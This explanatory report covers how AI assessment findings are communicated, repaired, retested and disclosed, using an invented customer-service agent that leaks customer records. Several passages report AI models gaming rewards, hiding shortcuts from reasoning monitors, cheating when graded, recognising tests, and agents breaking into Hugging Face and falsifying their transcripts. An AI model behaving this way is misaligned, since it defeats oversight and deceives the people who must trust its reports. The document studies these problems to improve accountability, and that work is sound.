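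The most important fact was at the bottom of the slide. The engineers gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times larger than the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in the tests to calibrate their damage model. Later analysis reduced this ratio to 400. Tufte suggested a more accurate title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

The slide was also harder to understand because it used "significant" and "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill the crew. CAIB concluded that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life.

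The engineers cut their briefing to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. The managers in charge of the mission then covered it in three minutes at their meeting.

The accident can't be blamed on the slide alone. Managers had refused the engineers' request for images of the wing, so the team had to try to prove the danger without the evidence that could have proved it. Recordings also show the meeting's leader hurrying towards the predetermined conclusion that the foam was not a safety issue. Nobody can know whether a better slide would have changed the decision, but a manager who wanted to challenge that conclusion would have needed the 640-fold gap in the title, or at least in the first line.

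AI assessments have similar gaps. Suppose an assessor tested a model with a budget of $100 per attempt, but the attackers the company fears could spend $100,000. That difference belongs beside the conclusion, because few executives will find it if the assessor discloses it in the ninth bullet point.

### How findings soften, and who may change them

CAIB found that information gets "rolled-up", abbreviated and simplified as it moves up a hierarchy, and that weak signals can disappear completely. This can happen even when each editor could defend their change. Suppose the assessor of the customer-service agent writes, "A customer can obtain another customer's record from the agent." The product manager thinks this sounds alarmist and changes it to "Under hostile conditions, the agent may disclose some customer data." The head of department has to fit a dozen items on one page and writes, "Testing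 found a data-handling issue, and a fix is in progress." The board then gets a slide with the words "Security testing: 97% passed", and the directors don't learn that strangers can read customers' addresses.

The 97% is correct, since 194 of the 200 trials produced no leak. If the assessor had also run 200 trials on each of four harmless matters, such as whether the agent swears at customers, and the agent had passed all 800, the overall pass rate would have been 99.4% with the same leak. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's *Best Practice* guidance, suggests average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and warns that summary statistics are not enough on their own. For F-07, the worst case is the 16% leak rate among trials that quoted another customer's order number, and an executive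 should see that figure before any average.

Averages can also make small differences look important. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may be no better, because its interval, about 79% to 92%, overlaps the first. A board choosing between two suppliers could easily treat the four-point difference as a reason to prefer one.

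Assessors should welcome some edits to a draft as legitimate. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditors missed and respond to preliminary conclusions, with controls to keep companies from unduly influencing the outcome. They recommend documenting the company's responses and including them in the final record where appropriate. Disputes that the normal review can't settle would go to arbitration or a similar process.

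In the customer-service case, the product manager might correct the version number, or point out that order numbers contain a random part that attackers can't guess. The second point would change the assessor's estimate of the danger, so the assessor should check it and, if it is true, rewrite the page. But the manager shouldn't be able to replace "can obtain" with "may disclose", lower the severity or remove the deadline. A manager who disagrees with the wording, severity or deadline can add a signed response below the assessor's text, so that the executive sees both views.

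The same rule should apply to every shorter version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that it is fair. A company could ask for the same attestation of the board's version, which might take only an email. The assessor should keep the old wording, the new wording and the name of whoever asked for the change. Assessors employed by the company need more protection, because the manager who wants softer wording may also decide their promotion. They should be able to send the original page directly to a board committee.

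### Whether directors should get the full report

Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and the relevant executives receive the complete, unredacted report, which they say is standard in other industries. Other employees could get a lightly redacted version. The full report would give the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning and the recommendations. Where no law requires a report to directors, managers whose work the report may criticise would no longer choose what directors see.

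Putting the assessor's original text in the same folder as the board slide is the best protection against softening, because any director can compare the two. It may work even if directors rarely do this, since a manager who knows the original is there has less reason to soften the findings. That effect is plausible, but Brundage and colleagues don't offer evidence of it from AI companies.

Too much detail can also overwhelm a board, and NASA had a similar problem. The shuttle programme's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards. For 4,222 of them, the most serious category, a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, and more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. CAIB called a system of this size exceedingly difficult to manage. A company could similarly overwhelm its directors by sending them 300 pages the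 night before a meeting, then later point out that the serious finding was included.

Every extra copy of the report also increases the risk that the trick behind F-07, which can be explained in one sentence, will leak before the repair.

These reasons justify controlling how directors receive the report, but they only weakly support withholding it. Directors should read the first page and have access to the full report, with working attack instructions kept in a secure reading room if necessary. One director or a small committee should read the whole report, with help from a technical adviser who doesn't work for the managers responsible for the product. The rest of the board can do a quick check by picking one sentence from the first page and asking someone to trace it to a transcript during the meeting. If nobody can, the board has reason to doubt the other sentences too.

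Access to the full report will do little for a board that has no technical adviser and no time to read it. Its directors could have the report for a year without noticing that the summary was wrong.

### The same finding, badly and well

Here is an invented first-page entry for F-07 of the kind that often survives several rounds of editing:

> "The agent performed strongly in security testing, with a 97% pass rate. We noted one edge case that may expose limited customer data under hostile conditions. Exploitation is unlikely. Engineering is working on an improvement."

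A better version, with the same facts and some invented practical details, would be:

> "A customer can get another customer's name, address and order history from the agent by quoting that customer's order number. We are confident of this because it happened in 6 of 200 hostile trials, and we confirmed in the code that the agent's lookup tool does not check who is asking. Any customer can try this now. It worked in 6 of the 37 trials that used an order number (16%). If that rate holds in new trials, someone who tries 20 times is likely (80% to nearly 100%) to get at least one record. We cannot take back an address once it has leaked. We recommend switching off record lookups until the repair passes a retest, and the chief operating officer needs to decide by 5 p.m. today. The engineers expect the repair and retest to take three days, during which customers would have to phone for order details.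 We do not know whether anyone has already done this, and searching past conversations would take about a day. We tested only in English. The evidence is in F-07."

| Weak version | Better version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "performed strongly", "97% pass rate" | 6 of 200 trials, and 6 of the 37 that used an order number | The average hid the attack that works, and praise came before the problem. |
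| "one edge case" | A customer can obtain another customer's details | The reader can picture what happens and who can do it. |
| "may expose" | "can obtain", with the reason for confidence | The assessor has confirmed the fault, so "may" understates the evidence. |
| "limited customer data" | Name, address and order history | The reader can judge the harm without relying on the writer's adjective. |
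| "Exploitation is unlikely" | The chance of success over 20 attempts | Nobody has measured how often people will try, so the trials can't support "unlikely". |
| "Engineering is working on an improvement" | A named decision-maker, a choice, a deadline and a cost | The weak version gives the executive nothing to decide. |
| No unknowns | Past misuse and other languages | The search could show that customers' details have already leaked. |
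| No reference | F-07 | Anyone can ask for the evidence. |

"Likely" is the strongest word that fits the whole range of the probability in the second paragraph. The 16% rate gives a 97% chance over 20 attempts, but the low end of that rate's interval gives only about 80%, which is below the climate panel's cut-off for "very likely".

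## Repair, retest and closure

On Monday, November 9, the chief operating officer reads the page on F-07 and switches off the customer-service agent's record lookups before the 5 p.m. deadline. Strangers can no longer use the agent to read customers' addresses, but the fault is still in the code, and customers now have to phone for order details. The finding should stay open until someone repairs the lookup tool and someone else shows that the repair works. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model. This agent is already on sale, so its developer has to go through the cycle while customers are using it.

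### The steps and their records

| Step | In the example | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Management response | The chief operating officer agrees that the fault exists and approves the repair | A signed reply to the finding, with reasons for any disagreement |
| Owner | The head of the agent's engineering team | One name, and the date that person accepted the job |
| Deadline | Retest finished by November 12 | The date, the reason for it and every later change |
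| Interim restriction | Record lookups off | When it began, a check that it works, and who may lift it |
| Repair | An identity check in the lookup tool | The code change, the new version number (4.2.2) and the cause it removes |
| Retest | New attacks on version 4.2.2 | A new evidence entry in the same form as the first |
| Closure | The assessor confirms the result and a risk manager signs | The reason for closing, the version it applies to and what would reopen the finding |
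| Acceptance of residual risk, if the repair falls short | F-11, the misquoted refund policy | What risk remains, who accepted it, why, and until when |

The management response should address the facts and the remedy separately. A manager may agree that the agent leaks records but prefer a different fix, such as making customers log in again. If the manager writes only "partially agree", later readers can't tell whether the manager disputed the leak or the fix.

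Each finding should have one person as its owner, because when a whole department owns a finding, often nobody takes responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the EU's code for general-purpose AI that covers responsibility for risk. The code asks developers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For F-07, a board committee could oversee the work, the head of engineering could own the risk, a risk team could track progress, and internal auditors could check that the process worked. The code also asks developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which matters because an owner without engineers can do little to fix the problem.

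A finding's priority ranking sets its first deadline. If that deadline changes, the tracker should keep the old dates, because otherwise a finding postponed four times will look as if it is on schedule.

Interim restrictions can be disruptive. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes one at Anthropic, which was creating training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) faster than its tools and staff could check them. In April 2026, the company froze all changes for about a month to the environments it used for its production models and rebuilt much of its review process. It found a problem in more than 10% of the environments and had to correct and certify those before using them again. The certification matters as much as the freeze because it gave Anthropic a condition for ending the restriction.

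The repair record has to include the cause that the repair removes. Two months before the freeze, Anthropic noticed during training that its Mythos Preview model was writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Engineers went back to a saved copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing. If they had only restored the saved copy, the model could have learned the habit again from the same environment.

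### Closing a finding without fixing it

The easiest way to close a finding is to dismiss it as a false positive. When Anthropic examined its training environments, it found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some alerts this way. Even an honest reviewer with a long queue and many false alarms will sometimes dismiss a real problem. A second person should therefore recheck a random sample of dismissals. If 10% of dismissals are wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong dismissal.

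A finding can also disappear through ordinary administration. Someone might merge F-07 into a project called "Improve agent security, 2027", which has no owner, or lower its severity rating until it drops off the board's list. The developer may also replace the agent and close every finding against the old one, although the new agent uses the same lookup tool.

A narrow repair is harder to spot because the engineers have done real work. They could block the wording of the six successful attacks, replay those attacks, see six refusals and close the finding, even though an attacker who rephrased the request would still get the record.

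A company may close a finding because the fix passed a retest, because somebody accepted the risk, because management disputed the finding, or because it retired the system. In each case the board sees one fewer open finding, so directors should ask how many findings the company closed for each reason. They can then ask to see the retest for one or two of those that passed.

### Accepting the risk that remains

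Some repairs only partly work, and some cost more than the harm they would prevent. F-11 may be such a case. Suppose the engineers rewrite the agent's instructions and add a filter, and the retest shows that a patient customer can still get it to misquote the refund policy in 4 of 200 long chats. The company could retrain the model, or it could accept the residual risk in writing. An invented acceptance might read:

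> "I accept the remaining risk of F-11 until February 9, 2027. The agent misquoted the refund policy in 4 of 200 hostile long chats (2%; 95% interval 0.8–5.0%). We will honour any refund it misquotes. Even at 5%, with 1,000 long chats a month and an average refund of $80, this would cost about $4,000 a month. Retraining the model would take six weeks and could change its other behaviour. This acceptance ends early if the cost passes $8,000 in any month, or if we let the agent issue refunds itself. Signed, chief operating officer."

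The expiry date prevents a temporary decision from becoming permanent through neglect, as happened with the NASA waivers that nobody had reviewed in ten years. The conditions for ending the decision early are figures and events that somebody can check, so the product team can't just decide that circumstances haven't changed much.

The person who signs a risk acceptance needs authority over the potential loss and preferably no bonus that depends on the launch. The company can accept the cost of a few mistaken refunds because it pays them, but most of the harm from F-07 would fall on customers, who haven't agreed to it. The board should decide whether to accept that kind of risk, and no one should accept a finding that crosses a stop threshold while the dangerous function is running.

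### What companies' public responses show

The Belfer Center study, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, appeared on November 18, 2026. The researchers collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on them.

| Group | Number | What it includes |
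|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120, in 449 reports | Distinct findings about frontier models |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | Findings that met risk criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| No qualifying company response | 154 of the 179 (86%) | No specific and proportionate response on the public record |
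| Policy uptake | 40 of the 211 (19%) | A documented policy response, which was binding in only one case |

A company's response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. If the developer of the customer-service agent fully fixed F-07 but announced only that "Version 4.2.2 includes security improvements," the fix would not count as a response, because the announcement names neither the repair nor the finding that led to it.

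The 86% therefore measures missing public evidence, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or include the repair in its next model without crediting anyone. It may also have learned of the problem first from its own tests. Companies had only about three months to respond publicly to findings from August 2026 before the study came out. Some findings may never have reached anyone who could act on them, since *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of a flaw-reporting culture and too few reporting channels among the obstacles to fixing AI systems.

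The other 25 findings also need caution, because a company can announce a new safeguard that doesn't work and the definition doesn't require a retest. So the study can't establish how many of the 179 problems still exist. It does show that in most cases a customer, insurer or official couldn't have learned from the public record whether the problem still existed, which is a serious failing whatever the companies did in private.

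The researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that similar formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Recent work by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives some support for this. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) reports that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made or promised changes after the ICO scrutinised them, and that the ICO is monitoring their progress. This isn't an exact comparison, because the ICO enforces existing data protection law and some of the changes are still promises. But the companies are publicly listed and a named body will check on them, which isn't true for most of the Belfer Center's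 findings. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) points out that the European Commission has also been able to request corrective measures from developers of general-purpose AI since August 2.

### When a repair hides the problem

A repair can remove the evidence of a fault without fixing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Training with such a penalty could reward the model either for taking fewer shortcuts or for writing about them less.

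*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the suspicious features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. This is a rough estimate, because a suspicious feature is not a confirmed shortcut.

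In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The mechanism probably does, because it requires only a penalty on the evidence that monitors rely on.

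The same thing can happen when training has a good purpose. According to Xataka, Mythos Preview learned to add many warnings and caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored them higher. A reader who counted caveats would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Mowshowitz adds that indirect pressure may still be making written reasoning harder to monitor. METR recommends that outside reviewers examine whether a developer's training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.

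For the customer-service agent, the equivalent mistake would be to train the model on conversations that an AI grader had marked as leaks. The agent might learn to stop printing addresses in a form the grader detects while still retrieving other customers' records. The retest should therefore use a measure that was not used in the repair. The lookup log is a good choice because it lists every record the agent retrieved, regardless of what the agent then wrote.

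### What a clean retest can show

Suppose the engineers finish the repair and the assessor runs 200 new attacks without a single leak. To find the highest leak rate that is still plausible, let p be the true rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of no leaks at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

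When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 clean trials it gives 3/200, or 1.5%. The Wilson interval for the same result has an upper limit of 1.9%, partly because it splits the 5% chance of error between both ends of the range, while the rule of three puts it all at the upper end. Either figure is acceptable if the report names the method.

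The rule also gives the number of trials a retest needs. To show that the leak rate is below 0.1%, the assessor needs about 3,000 trials (3/0.001) without a leak.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The last column is the one to show an executive, because two hundred clean trials may be mistaken for proof that the agent is safe. An agent can pass them all and still have a fault that a persistent attacker would probably find in an afternoon.

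With 1 leak in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 0.16%, and the assessor would need about 4,750 trials in total, with no second leak, to bring it below 0.1%. The assessor should set the number of trials and the passing score beforehand, because a team that can stop whenever the result looks good will often get a passing result by chance.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the agent will face the situation. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a reward-hacking test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan still recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

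Large retests can be expensive. A typical successful run of AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $504,000. Assessors can often afford thousands of short chats with a customer-service agent, but for long agent tasks they may have to report a weaker limit and ask the developer to restrict the agent.

F-07 takes less work to retest because its repair is ordinary code. An engineer can call the lookup tool directly, without the model, and ask for records that belong to somebody else. If the identity check contains no random element and covers every path to the records, a few dozen well-chosen calls and a careful reading of the code are better evidence than 3,000 conversations. F-11 can't be retested this way because its repair depends on how the model behaves.

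### New cases, and who runs them

The engineers have seen the original 200 attack scripts, so those scripts can no longer show whether the repair works in general. The assessor should rerun them to make sure the known attacks fail, but most of the retest should consist of attacks the engineers have never seen. For F-07, that means new wording, other languages, longer conversations, and requests that use a phone number or email address instead of an order number. Some trials should come from honest customers asking for their own records, because an agent that refuses everyone will pass any leak test.

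An Anthropic experiment shows how much the result of a retest can depend on the settings it covers. Researchers deliberately trained a Claude model in faulty environments that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that the model cheated at graded tasks but refused when ordinary users asked for help with a terrorist plot or tried to persuade it to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do both when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. The model would have passed a retest made up only of ordinary conversations. Retest results can also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested, and Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did.

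A team can also undermine a retest by repeating it until a version of the model passes. If a developer runs the same tests on many versions, uses the results to guide training and releases a version that passes, that version is bound to pass whether or not the problem has gone. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, made this criticism of the testing described in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card. Anthropic did not state a rule for when to stop, and nostalgebraist inferred that it continued until a version passed. But the argument applies to any team that works this way.

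Even a retest with new trials can pass a failed repair. Suppose the agent still leaks in 1% of attacks after a repair. A retest of 200 trials has a 13% chance of finding no leaks. If the engineers make five such repairs in a row and retest each one, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The report should therefore give the number of failed retests before the successful one, and the assessor should keep a final set of cases that nobody uses until the engineers say they have finished.

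The engineers can rerun the old attacks themselves, since this lets them check each change within minutes. Someone who doesn't report to the person responsible for the repair should write the new attacks and run the final retest. The original assessor knows the fault best and will be quicker. A new assessor may think of attacks the first one missed, which is worth the extra time when the harm would be severe.

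In practice the developer usually makes this choice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that frontier companies hold the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs, so they largely control what gets tested, who tests it and what becomes public. Charnock and colleagues add that most outside assessors have had no access to developers' live internal systems. An outsider may be able to confirm that a test copy of the agent no longer leaks, but not that the developer installed the same repair in the live product. The assessor should ask for access to the live systems when agreeing to the first assessment, since the developer has less reason to grant it once a finding looks closed.

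### What should reopen a finding

A retest result applies to the version the assessor tested. *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*, from the AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School, lists changes that may call for a new assessment of the AI tools the lab tests. Most of these changes are also relevant to the customer-service agent. The table adds new tools and new evidence to the list.

| Change | How it could bring back F-07 or F-11 |
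|---|---|
| New model or system version | The new model may ignore instructions that the old one followed. |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | A parcel-tracking tool may return addresses without an identity check. |
| New source of information | Shared help-desk notes may contain other customers' details. |
| Edited instructions, filters or other safeguards | Someone may remove the filter that kept F-11 under control. |
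| New use or new users | If the agent can issue refunds, a misquoted policy costs more. |
| Changes to logging or human oversight | The company may no longer notice a leak. |
| New evidence | A customer complains, or someone publishes a better attack. |

The AI Assurance Lab decides whether a repaired tool needs a limited retest or a new assessment, and confirms the scope and fee in writing before starting. This is sensible because a developer making that decision would be tempted to call every change minor. But an assessor that charges for the work is tempted to require more of it than necessary, so it should give its reasons.

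A developer that updates its agent every week can't commission 3,000 new attacks each time. It can automatically run the old attacks and the direct checks of the lookup tool before every release, and block the release if any attack succeeds or any check fails. The changes in the table should trigger a retest with new attacks. If the change is a new tool that reads customer records, the developer should finish the retest before connecting the tool to live data.

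## What is published, withheld and redacted

Suppose version 4.2.2 of the customer-service agent passes its retest on November 12 and the developer switches record lookups back on. Its engineers then discover they built the faulty lookup tool from a free code template that other companies also use. The assessor's report explains the order-number trick in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. People whose addresses were exposed have good reason to want the report published, but publishing it would also let attackers try the trick on other companies' agents.

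### Versions of one report

ISED, Canada's industry ministry, recommends layered disclosure, which gives different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. A report on the customer-service agent needs a fourth version for the businesses that license it. These businesses have to protect their own customers, but there are too many of them for shared details to stay secret.

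| Version | What it contains on F-07 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full, for the developer's board, executives and engineers | The whole evidence entry, with all 200 transcripts | The assessor's unused retest cases |
| Regulator's | The finding, its evidence, the search for past misuse and the dates of each step | Source code and unrelated business information, unless the regulator asks for them |
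| Business customers' | Affected versions, how to install the repair, how to search their own logs, what the retest could not rule out | The wording of the attacks; other customers' names |
| Public | What could happen and to whom, the method, the results, the version, the limits, and a note on what the assessor removed | The wording of the attacks, until other users of the template have had time to repair it |

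A shorter version can leave out detail, but it should reach the same conclusion as the full one. If the regulator reads that customers could obtain each other's records and the public reads only that the developer "strengthened privacy controls", the public has been misled.

Assessors should withhold some material even from the developer. SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics from its private tests and withholds the solutions, so that developers can't tune a model to particular tasks. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. Under the arrangement in the table, the engineers still get the transcripts, which they need for the repair, but not the new retest cases.

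### A test for each removal

When a developer asks an assessor to remove a passage, the assessor should ask what the removal would achieve. Preventing misuse can justify it, as can protecting a legitimate secret such as source code or personal data. If the removal would only spare the developer embarrassment, the passage should stay.

Few developers will admit that they want a passage removed because it is embarrassing, so the assessor has to examine the reason they give. The assessor can ask whether the developer would object to the same kind of information if it were flattering. A developer willing to publish a 97% pass rate can't plausibly argue that the 16% leak rate from the same 200 trials is a trade secret.

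Here are four invented requests about F-07:

| The developer asks to remove | Reason given | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the six successful attacks | Attackers could reuse it | Agree, but set a date for publishing it |
| Part of the lookup tool's code | Trade secret | Agree, and state that the assessor read the code and what it showed |
| The 16% leak rate | "Misleading out of context" | Refuse, and print the developer's explanation beside the figure |
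| The fact that the tool never checked who was asking | Security and trade secret | Delay it until other users of the template have had time to make repairs, then publish it |

The last request is the hardest because it is partly justified. The sentence would help attackers today, but it is also the most damaging one in the report, and the developer would probably like to keep it out for good. Withholding it for a limited time addresses the danger without hiding the failure permanently. Trade secrets may need protection for much longer, so it is better to replace them with something less specific, such as a range instead of an exact figure.

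### What the public version has to keep

ISED argues that evaluators should be as open as they safely can, and proposes a minimum for every report. Evaluators should state the purpose of the test, what uses the results apply to, what they measured and how, and which model or system they tested and with what settings. They should also explain the limits and uncertainty of the results and disclose any conflicts of interest. Beyond this minimum, ISED argues that the amount of detail should depend on how much harm the system could do.

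OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises the disclosures the company's playbook asks for. The list is more specific about elicitation than ISED's but omits conflicts of interest and the purpose of the test, although in September 2026 OpenAI separately called for assessors to disclose conflicts.

ISED argues for withholding some material for two reasons. Questions about making weapons and records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards could help someone cause harm, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. ISED suggests keeping part of each test private, but warns that this does little unless the private part is large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators have not agreed on how large it should be.

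An evaluator who withholds the questions can still describe how experts wrote and checked them, and make up harmless examples of the same type. ISED would let evaluators send the dangerous details securely to the developer or a government institute.

ISED's guidance works well when the evaluator alone decides what to withhold, but its categories omit trade secrets and it offers no procedure for settling a disagreement with the developer. SecureBio's rules go further on both points. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information for redaction, but developers may not redact results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

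SecureBio decides what is too dangerous to publish by consulting a reference set called BioTIER, people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement beside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. These are SecureBio's own policies, and readers can't check them against its contracts, but they are still useful because anyone can compare a SecureBio report with them.

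A redaction note that follows these rules can be short. For F-07, it might read:

> "The developer asked us to remove four passages. We removed part of the lookup tool's code, which does not affect our conclusions. We are withholding the wording of six attacks and one detail of the fault until January 12, 2027, because other companies may have the same problem. Until then, readers cannot check how easy the attack was. We kept the 16% leak rate and printed the developer's response beside it."

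### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers already use coordinated disclosure to publish flaws without helping attackers more than necessary. The finder tells the company privately and gives it a fixed time to repair the flaw before the finder publishes it. Immediate publication would give attackers a head start. Without a deadline, the company could postpone the repair indefinitely and the finder would have to keep quiet.

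For the code template, the assessor might notify its maintainers on November 13 and give them 60 days before publishing, unless a law requires earlier publication. If attackers start using the trick in December, the assessor should immediately publish a warning with protective steps, because secrecy would then mainly keep the victims uninformed. The assessor also needs permission to contact the maintainers, since it learned of the fault under a contract with the developer, and should negotiate that permission before the first test.

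Researchers with no contract have a different problem, because the company may treat their work as a breach of its rules. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can deter people from looking for flaws. In March 2025 they and 32 co-authors proposed a reporting system for flaws in general-purpose AI. It has three main parts:

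- **A standard flaw report.** The finder records the system, the time, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Tags help the developer decide what to repair first.
- **Legal protection.** Developers publish rules for researchers and promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that someone broke them.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** A central organisation receives reports and passes them to everyone who may need to act, including data providers, developers and the sites that host models.

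They also want developers to accept anonymous reports and to pay rewards ("bounties") for safety flaws as well as security flaws. Many companies take reports only by email, so an anonymous finder has no good way to follow the repair.

The coordination centre is meant for flaws that several developers' models share. A finder who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed. Once that company publishes its repair, attackers can try to exploit the same flaw in the others' models. Longpre and Appel add that companies often build models into their products without the public knowing, so nobody has a complete list of whom to warn.

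Telling more companies about a flaw makes it harder to decide when to publish. Suppose ten developers have the same flaw, and each independently has an 80% chance of repairing it within 90 days and a 5% chance of leaking it in that time. The chance that all ten repair it in time is only 11% (0.8^10), and the chance of at least one leak is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). A finder who waits for the slowest company will therefore probably wait more than 90 days, while the risk of a leak keeps growing.

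A centre could set one date for everyone and publish in two stages, first the existence of the flaw and ways to limit it, and later the method. It would also hold details of many unrepaired flaws, which would attract attackers. It would need the standing to publish on schedule even when a powerful company asked for another month.

### OpenAI's published contract terms

Assessors who test unreleased models work under contracts that the public can rarely read. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's own contracts. One excerpt allows assessors to use their results in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

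"Confidential information" includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them. An assessor who found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's consent to publish the finding. The definition covers individual versions of a model, so the finding could remain confidential even after OpenAI released a slightly different version. Other excerpts make the contract's terms confidential as well and end confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

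OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review. However, the contract excerpts it printed do not limit the grounds on which it can refuse approval. The published reports show that OpenAI does approve some publications, but they can't show how often it refuses or what assessors leave out to get approval. OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", so individual contracts may differ. It deserves credit for printing them, because readers can now see what an assessor may have agreed to.

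### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the clearest public account of how such terms work in practice. It reports on the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, and describes the investigators' access, the redactions and the rounds of editing. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the period they would examine. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairs.

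OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, and the visits eventually totalled six.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could support |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full collection of messages between agents arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time and chances to ask how staff had chosen them | A better account, based on only about 30% of the relevant activity |
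| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping the first set | An account based on a little over 90% of the activity |

After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could state what was missing. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would take much longer. The second draft said that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the calculation on a larger sample, confirmed this, and invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. They learned only on that third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A report published after the second visit would have missed this, even though the transcripts it relied on were genuine.

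OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases, but left out at least one because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

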